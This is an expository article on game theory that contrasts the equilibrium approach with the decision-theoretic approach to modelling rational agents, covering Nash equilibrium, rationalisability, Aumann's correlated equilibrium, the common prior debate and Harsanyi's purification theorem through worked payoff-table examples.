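# Equilibrium and expected-utility models of rational agents in multi-agent settings

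## What are the two ways to model other rational agents?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on the choices of more than one agent. Firms setting prices, bidders in an auction and programs trading with other programs all face such decisions. Each agent's best choice depends on what the others do, and the others face the same problem. Predicting such agents, or building one that acts well among them, requires a model of how the others choose.

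In the *equilibrium approach*, the analyst solves all the players' decisions together, looking for strategies that are best responses to one another. In the *decision-theoretic approach*, a player forms a probability distribution over what the others will do and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Both have roots in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory and gave the first systematic account of preferences that follow expected utility. Their notion of equilibrium mostly covered two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. John Nash extended it in 1950 to any number of players and any pattern of payoffs, and Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, credit that extension with helping to bring game theory into the centre of economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia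 of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), a research programme built on players' beliefs emerged in the 1980s in response to efforts to repair equilibrium analysis with intuitive criteria for which equilibria were reasonable.

### The basic terms

Two people, Ann and Bob, want to go to a concert together. One hall offers Bach and another Stravinsky. Both prefer Bach, but an evening alone is worth nothing to either of them. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, a chapter of an economics textbook, uses this situation as an example of a coordination game. A *game* has three parts: the players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Ann and Bob each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Numbers called *payoffs* represent their preferences, with Ann's first in each cell:

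| | Bob: Bach | Bob: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Bach** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *belief* is a player's probability distribution over the actions or strategies of the others. For example, Ann might believe that Bob will go to Bach with probability 0.6. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by the probabilities in the player's belief. For Ann, Bach has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and Stravinsky has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A *best response* is an action that maximises expected utility given a belief, so Ann's best response is Bach. In both approaches, a player is rational if she always chooses a best response to her own belief.

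Averages of this sort require payoffs that do more than rank outcomes. In *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a later chapter of the same book, Osborne (2004) considers a person who likes outcome *a* best, *b* next and *c* least. If the payoffs are 10, 9 and 0, the person prefers a certain *b* to a gamble between *a* and *c* unless the chance of *a* is at least nine in ten. If they are 10, 1 and 0, the person prefers the gamble whenever the chance of *a* is above one in ten. The choices are very different even though the ranking is the same. Such payoffs already include a player's attitude to risk, and they need not be proportional to money.

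A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's own actions. In matching pennies, for example, two people each show one side of a coin. One wins a dollar if the sides match, and the other wins it if they differ. A player whose opponent can predict their choice will lose, so each should show heads with probability one half. Theorists disagree about what these probabilities mean. The player may really be randomising, or there may be a large population of players, half of whom always show heads. Or the probabilities may describe only the opponent's uncertainty. If Ann is playing Bob, her mixed strategy is then Bob's belief about what she will do.

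A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Both going to Bach is one, because whoever switched would drop from 2 to 0. Holt and Roth describe the condition as an announcement test, in which all the players announce their strategies at the same moment and nobody wants to reconsider. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Matching pennies has no equilibrium without them, because whichever sides the two players show, one of them would rather have shown the other side.

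### Predicting first, or solving together

In *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory*, Gmytrasiewicz (2002) set out to design software agents that must deal with other agents without a protocol agreed in advance. To explain the choice of method, the paper quotes a 1991 textbook by the game theorist Roger Myerson, which contrasts two approaches. In the decision-theoretic approach, a player first tries to predict what the others will do, then solves her own problem. Game theorists usually analyse and solve all the players' problems together, "like a system of simultaneous equations in several unknowns".

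The comparison with equations is nearly literal. Write *b*₁ for the function that gives Ann's best response to each action of Bob's, and *b*₂ for Bob's. When each player always has a single best response, Osborne shows, a pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

*a*₁ = *b*₁(*a*₂) and *a*₂ = *b*₂(*a*₁).

Neither line can be solved without the other, because each contains the other player's unknown. In the decision-theoretic approach, Ann solves only her own line. She replaces *a*₂ with her belief about Bob and finds her best response to that belief. She may well have used Bob's decision problem to form the belief, but she needs no guarantee that he has solved it, or that he has solved it as she would. Gmytrasiewicz describes this as a change from the standpoint of an outside observer of the whole game to that of one participant with her current knowledge.

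Players maximise expected utility in both of the approaches Myerson contrasts, but the equilibrium approach adds a demanding restriction on their beliefs. Osborne breaks the theory of Nash equilibrium into two components: each player chooses rationally given her belief about the others, and every player's belief is correct. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, likewise distinguishes equilibrium from rationality by the assumption that every agent's belief about the others is exactly right.

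Some introductions draw the line elsewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes decision theory, where outcomes depend on "moves of nature" with given likelihoods, from game theory, where players work out the likelihoods by asking how their opponents will reason. This distinction fits a gambler at a roulette wheel but not the decision-theoretic approach to games, which also involves detailed reasoning about opponents. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes that approach better. On his account, other agents' acts are facts about an uncertain world, like chance events, and one has degrees of belief about them. The agents' utilities matter as evidence because, together with a belief that the agents are rational, they help predict what the agents will do.

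Osborne suggests that players could come to hold correct beliefs through experience. In his account, there is a large population of people who could play Ann's part and another of people who could play Bob's. One member of each is drawn at random for every round. After many rounds, a player knows how typical opponents behave, but nothing about her particular opponent. If behaviour has settled down, her belief is right, and a Nash equilibrium describes the steady state. Osborne acknowledges that this does not explain how a steady state could arise when nobody has played before.

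Gmytrasiewicz has a harsher objection. To justify an equilibrium, the paper argues, agents need common knowledge: everyone knows the relevant facts, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Agents who communicate over channels that can lose messages cannot reach that state in finite time. As a criticism of equilibrium in general this goes too far, because the players in Osborne's steady state need only know what opponents usually do. It has much more force against the use of equilibrium for agents meeting for the first time, which is the case Gmytrasiewicz cares about. (Exactly which beliefs about one another's rationality would suffice is a matter for theorems, and the conditions turn out to be weaker than full common knowledge in some games and stronger than mere rationality in most.)

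In some games, both approaches give the same answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two suspects each either stay quiet or inform on the other. Each gets 2 if both stay quiet and 1 if both inform. If only one informs, the informer gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose Ann believes that Bob will stay quiet with probability *q*. Her expected payoff is 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* if she informs and 2*q* if she stays quiet. Informing is better by 1 whatever *q* is, so it is her best choice regardless of where her belief comes from or how accurate it is.

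### One game, both approaches

In the concert game, a player's best choice depends heavily on what they believe the other will do. Under the equilibrium approach, the analyst first checks the four combinations of definite choices. It is an equilibrium for both players to choose Bach, and also for both to choose Stravinsky, because a player who gets 1 at Stravinsky would get 0 by switching to Bach alone. The two combinations in which the players go to different concerts are not equilibria, since either player would gain by joining the other.

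There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Ann will randomise only if both concerts give her the same expected payoff. If Bob goes to Bach with probability *q*, her expected payoff is 2*q* from Bach and 1 − *q* from Stravinsky, and these are equal when *q* = 1/3. The game is symmetric, so in this equilibrium each goes to Bach with probability 1/3. They end up at different concerts with probability 4/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than either of the other equilibria would give them.

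A decision-theoretic player does the same arithmetic but doesn't go on to solve for an equilibrium. Ann goes to Bach if 2*q* > 1 − *q*, which means she thinks the probability that Bob goes to Bach is above 1/3. Below 1/3, she goes to Stravinsky. If she has no idea what Bob will do and treats his two choices as equally likely, she goes to Bach. She never needs to randomize, because at least one definite action is always among her best responses.

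The decision-theoretic player goes to Bach if they think the other will be there with probability above 1/3, whereas in the mixed equilibrium 1/3 is how often each player goes to Bach. If meeting at Bach were worth 9 to each player instead of 2, both numbers would fall to 1/10. The decision-theoretic player would then sensibly need much less evidence that the other will be there. In the mixed equilibrium, however, the players would go to Bach *less* often than before, because each player's probabilities have to keep the other indifferent. It is hard to believe that two people would respond this way to learning that the Bach concert is superb.

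Suppose Ann thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Bob will go to Bach, while Bob thinks there is only a 0.2 probability that Ann will. Ann goes to Bach for an expected payoff of 1.2, Bob goes to Stravinsky for an expected payoff of 0.8, and both get nothing. Each acted rationally, but the result is not an equilibrium because each was wrong about where the other would probably go. Assuming a pure equilibrium rules out this outcome but doesn't determine where either of them should go. With the decision-theoretic approach, each has a definite choice, but there is no guarantee that their choices will match.

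A list of pure equilibria also doesn't show how confident players must be in each other to aim for the better one. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Garrido-Merchán uses payoffs of 4 each for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 1 for hunting the stag alone. Like the concert game, this one has two pure equilibria, and one is better for both players. If a hunter believes the other will hunt the stag with probability *q*, hunting the stag is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) and the hare is worth 3, so the stag is the better choice only if *q* is more than two-thirds. Two hunters with no idea what to expect would therefore both go for the hare, whereas two equally uncertain concert-goers would both go to Bach.

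### Which equilibrium?

*Equilibrium selection* is the problem of deciding which equilibrium players will, or should, play when a game has several. Nash's definition does not settle it, and Osborne calls the theory "neutral" on this question. The economist Ken Binmore compared the difficulty to choosing the right root of a quadratic equation without knowing what problem the equation came from, a comparison Gmytrasiewicz repeats.

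The number of equilibria can grow quickly. One of Gmytrasiewicz's test cases has two defence units, each with three interceptors, facing six incoming missiles. In a simplified version where all the missiles are equally dangerous and all the interceptors equally accurate, each unit does best to fire at the three missiles the other leaves alone. Every division of the six missiles into three for each unit is therefore an equilibrium. There are twenty such divisions, so the units need more than the equilibrium concept to choose their targets.

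Osborne thinks that two people playing the concert game in a laboratory would probably settle on the equilibrium that is better for both, but it is less clear that this happens outside the laboratory. Some people argue that buyers ended up with VHS even though the Beta video format was better, because each buyer mainly wanted to own what the others owned. Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960 that people often coordinate on *focal points*, equilibria that stand out for reasons other than their payoffs. If two people must each divide $100 into two piles, and are paid only if their divisions agree, every division is an equilibrium and $50–$50 is the obvious choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that focal points depend on the players' culture and background, and that they have never been part of mainstream game theory's formal structure.

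A decision-theoretic player can treat a focal point like any other evidence about the other player, which is a real advantage. Gmytrasiewicz's claim that the decision-theoretic calculation escapes the whole problem by giving a single answer seems too generous, because that answer depends on the belief that the player or her designer put in. Suppose that Bach and Stravinsky were equally good, with a payoff of 1 for meeting at either. Ann should then go wherever she thinks Bob is more likely to be. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her calculation doesn't choose between them, and neither does the equilibrium approach. The selection problem has become the problem of where to get the belief, which is often easier to solve.

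### Prediction, advice and training target

Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two approaches arises because they use models for different purposes. A model can be used to predict what agents will do, advise a player, or define the result a training algorithm should reach.

A model used for prediction is judged by whether people or programs behave as it implies. When they don't, separating the assumption of rational choice from the assumption of correct beliefs helps to identify why. If experienced players in the concert game keep choosing different concerts, their beliefs may be wrong. But wrong beliefs cannot explain why players keep staying quiet in the prisoner's dilemma, Osborne points out, because informing is the best response to every belief. Either the players are not maximising their payoffs or the payoffs in the table do not reflect what they care about.

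The equilibrium approach suits a planner or mediator who advises all the players, while the decision-theoretic approach suits a participant. Holt and Roth argue that an adviser to *all* the players has to recommend an equilibrium, since otherwise at least one of them would do better by ignoring the advice while the others followed it. An adviser to both Ann and Bob can send them to Bach. An adviser to Ann alone can't direct Bob, so if he is probably on his way to Stravinsky, Ann should go there too, however much better the Bach equilibrium would have been for both. In a game that she plays once, the only opinion of Ann's that matters is her opinion about what Bob will do, a point that Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey made in 1982.

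The use of equilibrium as a training target comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward. Garrido-Merchán observes that a game theorist treats a solution such as Nash equilibrium as a prediction only in a weak sense. It is a set of strategies consistent with an account of rational agents, and the theorist doesn't claim that anyone will reach it. A reinforcement-learning researcher treats the same solution as the point to which an algorithm should converge, and judges the algorithm by whether it does. Nash equilibrium works well as a consistency condition but badly as a target. With one agent, the best achievable payoff is a single number, and any policy that attains it is good enough. With several agents, there may be many equilibria with different payoffs. In the concert game, two programs that have converged to a Nash equilibrium may be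 earning 2 each, 1 each or 2/3 each.

A unique equilibrium can also be a poor target. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the two players get a combined payoff of 6 if both cooperate, but only 2 in the game's one equilibrium. A designer who asks for equilibrium play in this game is therefore choosing the lower total, perhaps without noticing.

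## What does rationality alone reveal about what others will do?

Once Ann has a belief about what Bob will do, she can calculate which concert to choose. Kadane and Larkey discussed where that belief should come from in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), part of an exchange in *Management Science*. They treated probabilities as a person's own degrees of belief, and argued that a player needs a probability for each thing her opponent might do, which no norm of rationality supplies. Isaac Levi explains in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998) that, on their view, whether Bob is rational and whether he thinks Ann is rational are empirical questions for Ann, just like the question of what he wants. She should use whatever evidence she has about how he behaves. Two players could do all this faultlessly without reaching a Nash equilibrium or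 any other solution that game theorists have proposed.

Much of the usual classification of games then loses its importance. Ann weights payoffs by probabilities in the same way whether she faces one opponent or five, and whether or not their interests conflict with hers. Kadane and Larkey thought the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly mattered more than conventional theory implied.

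John Harsanyi, who had developed the theory of games in which players lack information about one another, replied in the same issue with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1982). He argued that solution concepts such as Nash equilibrium are meant to define rational behavior when all the players expect each other to act rationally. A player who rejects these concepts ignores important information, because she knows that her opponents are rational and expect her to be rational too. Harsanyi thought the concepts could also provide a rough guide to what less rational opponents will do.

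The argument continued into 1983. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* called the two orientations "virtually first cousins" but held that managers should attend to their differences. Roth and Schoumaker (1983) added empirical results in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. Kadane and Larkey returned to the debate in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, complaining that researchers often confuse claims about how people should decide with claims about how they do.

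Stalnaker's view that games call for no special concept of rationality supports Kadane and Larkey, but one can accept it and still think Harsanyi was partly right. If Ann believes that Bob is rational, her probabilities for his moves should be consistent with that belief. The dispute is then about how much this consistency restricts those probabilities, which can be answered mathematically.

### What common belief in rationality rules out

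Ann and Bob have *common belief in rationality* if each is certain that the other is rational, each is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on without end. (It is belief rather than knowledge because the certainty could be mistaken.) A *rationalisable strategy* is one that a rational player could choose under this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with the following game:

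| | Bob: *l* | Bob: *c* | Bob: *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: *x*** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: *y*** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: *z*** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

If Ann knew nothing about Bob, she could reasonably choose *z*. For example, if she thought he was equally likely to play *l* and *r*, *z* would be worth 2 to her, *x* 1.5 and *y* 1. But *r* gives Bob nothing whatever Ann does, while *l* always gives him at least 1. One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it does better against everything the opponents might do, so *l* strictly dominates *r*, and a rational Bob will not play *r*. If Ann believes that Bob is rational, she gives *r* a probability of zero. Then *z* is worth nothing to her, and *x* and *y* are both better. If Bob believes that Ann is rational and that she believes he is, he can rule out *z*.

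The process stops there. Ann may play *x* or *y* and Bob may play *l* or *c*, which leaves four possible outcomes. Only two of them, *x* with *l* and *y* with *c*, are pure Nash equilibria. The other two give each player 1 instead of 3, but the players' reasoning doesn't rule them out. Ann might play *x* because she expects *l*, and expect *l* because she thinks Bob expects *x*. Bob might play *c* because he expects *y*, and expect *y* because he thinks Ann expects *c*. Each can extend this chain of beliefs indefinitely without attributing an irrational choice to anyone, even though each is wrong about what the other will play.

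B. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed rationalisability in 1984, explicitly aiming to return game theory to decision-theoretic foundations. Tan and Werlang, and Brandenburger and Dekel in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (1987), established the general result that under common belief in rationality, players choose only strategies that survive repeated elimination of strictly dominated ones, and that every combination of surviving strategies is consistent with that belief.

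*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2012) proves both halves of a version of the theorem without probabilities. The first half holds because a rational player never chooses a dominated strategy. Everyone believes this, so everyone reasons about the smaller game that remains, and the same argument applies again. For the second half, Bonanno constructs a situation in which any combination of surviving strategies may occur and each player knows only her own choice. No surviving strategy dominates another, so every player chooses rationally in every case, and everyone can believe that they all do. The second half matters more for the 1982 debate because it means no argument from common belief in rationality could rule out any of the surviving strategies.

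In Bonanno's example, each player has four strategies, and four rounds of elimination reduce these to two. None of the four remaining outcomes is a pure equilibrium, since in each of them one of the players would rather switch. The example also shows how much the result depends on the depth of the players' beliefs. In one situation, both players choose rationally and each believes that the other does, but neither believes that the other believes that both are choosing rationally. The second player then chooses a strategy that the third round of elimination would remove.

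Harsanyi was therefore right that rationality is informative, and Kadane and Larkey were wrong if they meant that a player can never learn from it. It determines the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma and rules out five of the nine outcomes in the game above. But in many games it reveals very little. In the concert game and matching pennies, neither player has a dominated strategy, so common belief in rationality leaves every outcome possible. Ann can be certain that Bob is rational, and that he is certain she is, without being able to infer which concert he will attend.

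With three or more players, which choices are rational depends on which beliefs the theory allows. In an example by Adam Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg, restated here and worked through in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a third player, Charles, chooses one of three bets on Ann and Bob. The first pays 3 if Ann goes to Bach, the second pays 3 if Ann goes to Stravinsky, and the third pays 2 if Ann and Bob go to the same concert. If Charles is sure that they will be together but thinks the two concerts equally likely, the third bet is worth 2 and the others are worth 1.5 each. If he thinks that their choices are statistically independent, the third bet is never best. When Ann's likelier concert has probability α, a bet on that concert is worth 3α, while the third bet is worth at most 2α.

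Bernheim and Pearce's definition requires independent beliefs, but there is nothing irrational about the alternative. Charles need not suspect a secret agreement. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the example of two players who went to the same business school. A third player who doesn't know what the school teaches may expect them to act alike without being able to guess how. Brandenburger and Dekel's version of the theorem accordingly allows correlated beliefs about opponents. (Beliefs that tie an opponent's choice to one's *own* are another matter, since they could make even a dominated strategy look attractive.)

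Players who move in turn can learn more, because a move is evidence about the mover's beliefs. Suppose Ann could stay at home for a guaranteed payoff of 1.5, and Bob sees that she has gone out. Going to Stravinsky would give her at most 1. If she is rational, she must be going to Bach and must think it at least 75% likely that Bob will be there, so he should go there too. Game theorists call this inference *forward induction*.

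Reasoning from rationality alone becomes harder when a player makes a move that common belief in rationality ruled out. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue, and reasoning backwards from the last move implies that the first player should stop at once. If she continues, the second player must give up one of his beliefs. Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny argued in 1988 that he cannot know both that rationality is common knowledge and that his turn has come. He might treat her move as an isolated slip or as a sign of how she will play later. Theorists have reached apparently contradictory conclusions about such games, and the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes the differences to assumptions about how players revise their beliefs after a surprise.

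### Aumann's correlated equilibrium

Aumann tried to reconcile the two approaches. In what he calls the Bayesian view, a person can assign probabilities to everything she is unsure of, including the choices of rational opponents. The rival view allows probabilities only for events that no rational decision maker controls, and uses an equilibrium concept for the rest. Aumann argued that equilibrium follows from the Bayesian view if the notion of equilibrium is broader than Nash's.

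Aumann's model starts with a set of possible states of the world. Each state is a complete description of the world, including what every player does. Each player has a *prior*, which is her probability distribution over the states before she receives any private information. She then learns something that rules out some states, and her belief about the other players is her prior conditioned on what she has learned. Aumann assumes that all players have the same prior, which game theorists call a *common prior*. If every player maximises expected utility in every state, the resulting probabilities of the players' combinations of actions form a *correlated equilibrium*.

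Suppose a device selects a combination of actions at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only her own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by disobeying while the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' suggested actions are independent.

Aumann's example is the game of Chicken, in which each player does best to dare if the other yields, but both do badly if both dare:

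| | Bob: yield | Bob: dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ann: dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure Nash equilibria, one player yields and the other dares. In the mixed equilibrium, each player yields with probability 2/3, so both dare at once with probability 1/9. Yielding then has an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and daring has the same expected payoff, 7 × 2/3 = 14/3.

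Now suppose that the device picks one of the three outcomes other than 0, 0, each with probability 1/3. If Ann's instruction is to dare, she knows Bob's is to yield, so she obeys because she prefers 7 to 6. If her instruction is to yield, Bob is equally likely to yield or dare. Her expected payoff is then (6 + 2)/2 = 4 if she obeys and 7/2 = 3.5 if she disobeys. She therefore obeys in both cases, and by symmetry so does Bob. Each gets an average of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, more than the 14/3 of the mixed equilibrium. No lottery over the Nash equilibria could give both players 5, because their combined payoff is 9 in the pure equilibria and 28/3 in the mixed one.

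In Aumann's theorem, the players' private information can replace an actual device, whether it comes from rumours, experience or another source. In Chicken, Ann might yield when what she has heard suggests that Bob is equally likely to yield or dare, and dare when it makes her sure that he will yield. Each player makes a definite choice based on her own information, and the correlated equilibrium describes the pattern of choices as seen by an observer without that information.

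The proof takes fewer than a dozen lines. If Ann is rational, then whenever her information leads her to dare, daring is at least as good for her as yielding. Daring is therefore also at least as good on average across those cases, which is the condition for her to obey an instruction to dare. The same argument covers her other actions and Bob's. Ann's averages use her prior and Bob's use his, so the two sets of conditions describe a single distribution only if the priors are the same.

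For two players, these conditions are a list of linear inequalities. Write *p*(*j*, *k*) for the probability that Ann takes action *j* and Bob takes action *k*, and *u* for Ann's payoff. For every action *j* and every alternative *q*,

Σₖ [*u*(*j*, *k*) − *u*(*q*, *k*)] *p*(*j*, *k*) ≥ 0,

and there is a matching set for Bob. As Aumann points out, this makes correlated equilibria simpler to compute than Nash equilibria.

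In the concert game, the inequalities imply that if Ann and Bob have a common prior, they go to different concerts with probability at most 4/9, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. Without a common prior, two rational players could miss each other every time. But a common prior doesn't determine which concert they should attend, since always meeting at Bach and always meeting at Stravinsky both satisfy the inequalities. A device also can't get the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma to stay quiet, because a suspect told to do so would still do better by informing.

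Kadane and Larkey concluded that Bayesian theory does not determine what players will think of one another, and that game theorists should look to psychology for the answer. Aumann thought they had ignored that a rational player must consider how the others reason about him. Aumann's theorem gives an answer, but it relies on an assumption that Kadane and Larkey had no reason to accept.

### The dispute over the common prior

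Aumann describes the common prior as the only part of the model that is not a tautological consequence of the Bayesian approach. One can always construct a prior that would have produced a given player's present beliefs, but assuming that a single prior could have produced every player's beliefs is a substantive claim.

Aumann defends the common prior assumption by distinguishing probabilities from utilities, which express tastes. It makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is, but not what one's tastes should be, and people criticise one another for wishful thinking. Aumann argues that two people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Under a common prior, people can disagree only because they know different things. Economists had already been assuming common priors for years, usually without comment, in work on auctions,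 insurance, bargaining and much else.

There is also an argument from what happens without the assumption. In the following zero-sum game, the numbers are Ann's gains and Bob's losses:

| | Bob: left | Bob: middle | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Ann: middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Ann: bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Ann can guarantee herself 1 by playing top, and Bob can hold her to 1 by playing left. Aumann finds the case for these strategies extremely compelling, and with a common prior they are the only correlated equilibrium. But if the priors differ, Ann may play middle or bottom, thinking she has a 2/3 chance of winning 9, while Bob plays middle or right, thinking her chance is only 1/3. Each then expects to win 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3 from the other, although they cannot both win. Both prefer this to the 2 they would expect from their safe strategies, so both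 are maximising expected utility.

Aumann calls this a "conceptual inconsistency" between the players that hides the conflict of interest the theory is supposed to analyse. The general results are even weaker. In any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (those for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better), different priors can support an equilibrium in which each player expects nearly the best payoff in the table, so the theory predicts very little. But Kadane and Larkey could reply that people do bet against each other, each expecting to win, and that a theory which excludes such bets may make precise but false predictions.

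The defence is also less secure when the players have different backgrounds. Aumann allows "information" to include experience, upbringing and even genes. Almost any difference of opinion could then count as a difference in information, which makes the common-prior assumption hard to refute. The prior also becomes hard to interpret, because it would have to be the opinion a person held before having any experience, upbringing or genes. A common prior is a good description of two card players who know the composition of the deck, but for two strangers deciding between concerts, it assumes away much of what each would like to know about the other.

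The disagreement has continued. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, treats Aumann's result as one of the most significant in this literature and the common prior as its controversial premise. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that correlated equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of Bayesian rationality. Brandenburger and Dekel show that, without a common prior, the rationalisable strategies, with correlated beliefs allowed, correspond to a form of equilibrium in which the players' priors may differ. The equilibrium and decision-theoretic approaches then agree, but only because this equilibrium does not require anyone's beliefs to be right.

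### What Nash equilibrium requires

Nash equilibrium is a stronger condition than rationalisability or correlated equilibrium. Osborne's two components of Nash equilibrium imply that rational players reach a pure equilibrium if each is right about what the other will do.

Two players can be in a Nash equilibrium without either believing that the other is rational. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, which has the same payoffs as the concert game, Ann and Bob both go to Stravinsky, which is a Nash equilibrium, and each is certain, correctly, that the other will. But Ann thinks there is a one-half probability that Bob is going to Stravinsky while believing that she is equally likely to be at either concert. With that belief he ought to go to Bach, so Ann thinks there is an even chance that Bob is making a mistake.

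Common knowledge of rationality is therefore not necessary for Nash equilibrium, and the four surviving outcomes in the three-by-three game show that it is not sufficient either. Equilibrium depends on whether the players are right about each other's choices, which they can be while doubting an opponent's rationality and may not be even when they are certain of it.

A mixed equilibrium needs different conditions, because no one can know in advance what a randomising opponent will do. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, state these conditions in terms of *conjectures*, which are players' beliefs about what the others will do. If two players each know the payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, then their conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

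Suppose that Ann's conjecture gives positive probability to Bob's going to Bach. She knows that he is rational, and she knows his payoffs and his conjecture about her, so Bach must be a best response to that conjecture. The same holds for every action that either player considers possible for the other. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other conjecture, which is what a mixed equilibrium requires.

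Each player has to know these things, but nobody has to know that the others know them. Aumann and Brandenburger conclude that common knowledge plays a smaller role than people had supposed. Gmytrasiewicz's objection, that agents with unreliable communication channels can never reach common knowledge, therefore fails for two players. A related objection still holds, because Ann has to know the exact probabilities Bob has in mind, and two agents meeting for the first time would usually have no way to find out.

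With three or more players, the conditions are much stronger. The players must have a common prior, they must know the payoffs and one another's rationality, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Otherwise Ann and Charles might have different conjectures about Bob, and no single mixed strategy for Bob would represent both. The conditions rule this out because, as Aumann had proved earlier, people with a common prior cannot have different probabilities for the same event if those probabilities are common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples to show that their conditions are tight. The number of players therefore makes a great difference to whether several players' beliefs will fit together, although Kadane and Larkey's view that it is unimportant from the subjective point of view is true of one player's calculation.

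Even when these conditions hold, the players' actions need not be an equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob each think there is a 1/3 chance that the other will go to Bach, and each knows that the other thinks so. Their conjectures form the mixed equilibrium of the concert game. Both are indifferent between the concerts, so Ann may go to Bach and Bob to Stravinsky without either making a mistake. The theorem is about their beliefs, so it gives an observer only probabilities for where each will go.

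### Mixed strategies as other people's uncertainty

Aumann and Brandenburger interpret a player's mixed strategy as what the other players believe she will do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had defended actual randomising as a way to conceal one's choice, but that reason doesn't apply to the concert game, where Ann wants Bob to know where she is going. Aumann also found it hard to believe that serious people base important decisions on a coin flip. And a player gains nothing herself by randomising with the right probabilities, which serve only to keep the *other* player indifferent.

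Harsanyi's 1973 *purification theorem* gets around this problem. Suppose each player's payoffs vary slightly with a mood that only she can observe. In the concert game, let each player get a small bonus *m* for going to Bach, equally likely to be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. If Bob goes to Bach with probability *q*, Ann should go there when 2*q* + *m* is more than 1 − *q*. When both players follow this rule and expect each other to, each goes to Bach if the bonus is above about 0.036, which happens about 32% of the time. Neither player randomizes, and each has one best choice except in an exact tie, but the choice looks random to the other player, who can't see the mood. As the range of moods shrinks towards zero, the frequency approaches the original mixed equilibrium's probability of 1/3. Harsanyi proved that almost all mixed equilibria can arise in this way.

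Harsanyi defended game theory's solution concepts in 1982, although he had already done much to turn mixed strategies into statements about uncertainty. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who took what he called a "puristic Bayesian position", still thought Harsanyi's work was closer to game theory than to decision theory. In *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, Spohn (2001) criticized the zero-sum game, usually considered the safest part of the subject.

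Aumann took the idea further by dropping the moods and relying only on the players' uncertainty about one another's actions. He thought this made mixed equilibria look rather unnatural, because they require each player to act as if she knew exactly what the others believed about her. Correlated equilibrium doesn't require this. Suppose two players each have two actions, and three of the four combinations have probability 0.3 while the fourth has probability 0.1. Depending on her own action, the first player assigns the second player's actions either equal probabilities or probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. The second player can never tell which of these beliefs the first player holds, and most people who deal with one another are in a similar position.

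### Where correct beliefs could come from

Tan and Werlang were among the first to object that the conditions for Nash equilibrium seem to contradict the description of the game. The players choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices, yet the theory requires them to know those choices, or at least the beliefs behind them. Neither the payoffs nor the players' rationality explains how they could know this.

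The usual defence of equilibrium appeals to facts outside the game. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road both keep to the side that is customary in their country, and each correctly predicts what the other will do without needing to work out the other's reasoning. History, convention, culture or experience with the same kind of opponent can supply correct beliefs. The defence is most convincing for coordination games, because once a convention exists everyone has a reason to follow it. Herbert Gintis, in a chapter on social norms, describes a norm as the "choreographer" of a correlated equilibrium. Like Aumann's device, it gives each person a part to play, and people play their parts because they expect the others to do so.

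Brandenburger and Friedenberg similarly argue that a theorist who writes down a set of possible beliefs for the players has already ruled out others, and that the context of the game, such as its history and conventions, justifies ruling them out. A visitor from a country where people drive on the other side of the road may be as rational as the local drivers and still expect them to drive on the wrong side, so predicting what he will do requires knowing where he learned to drive.

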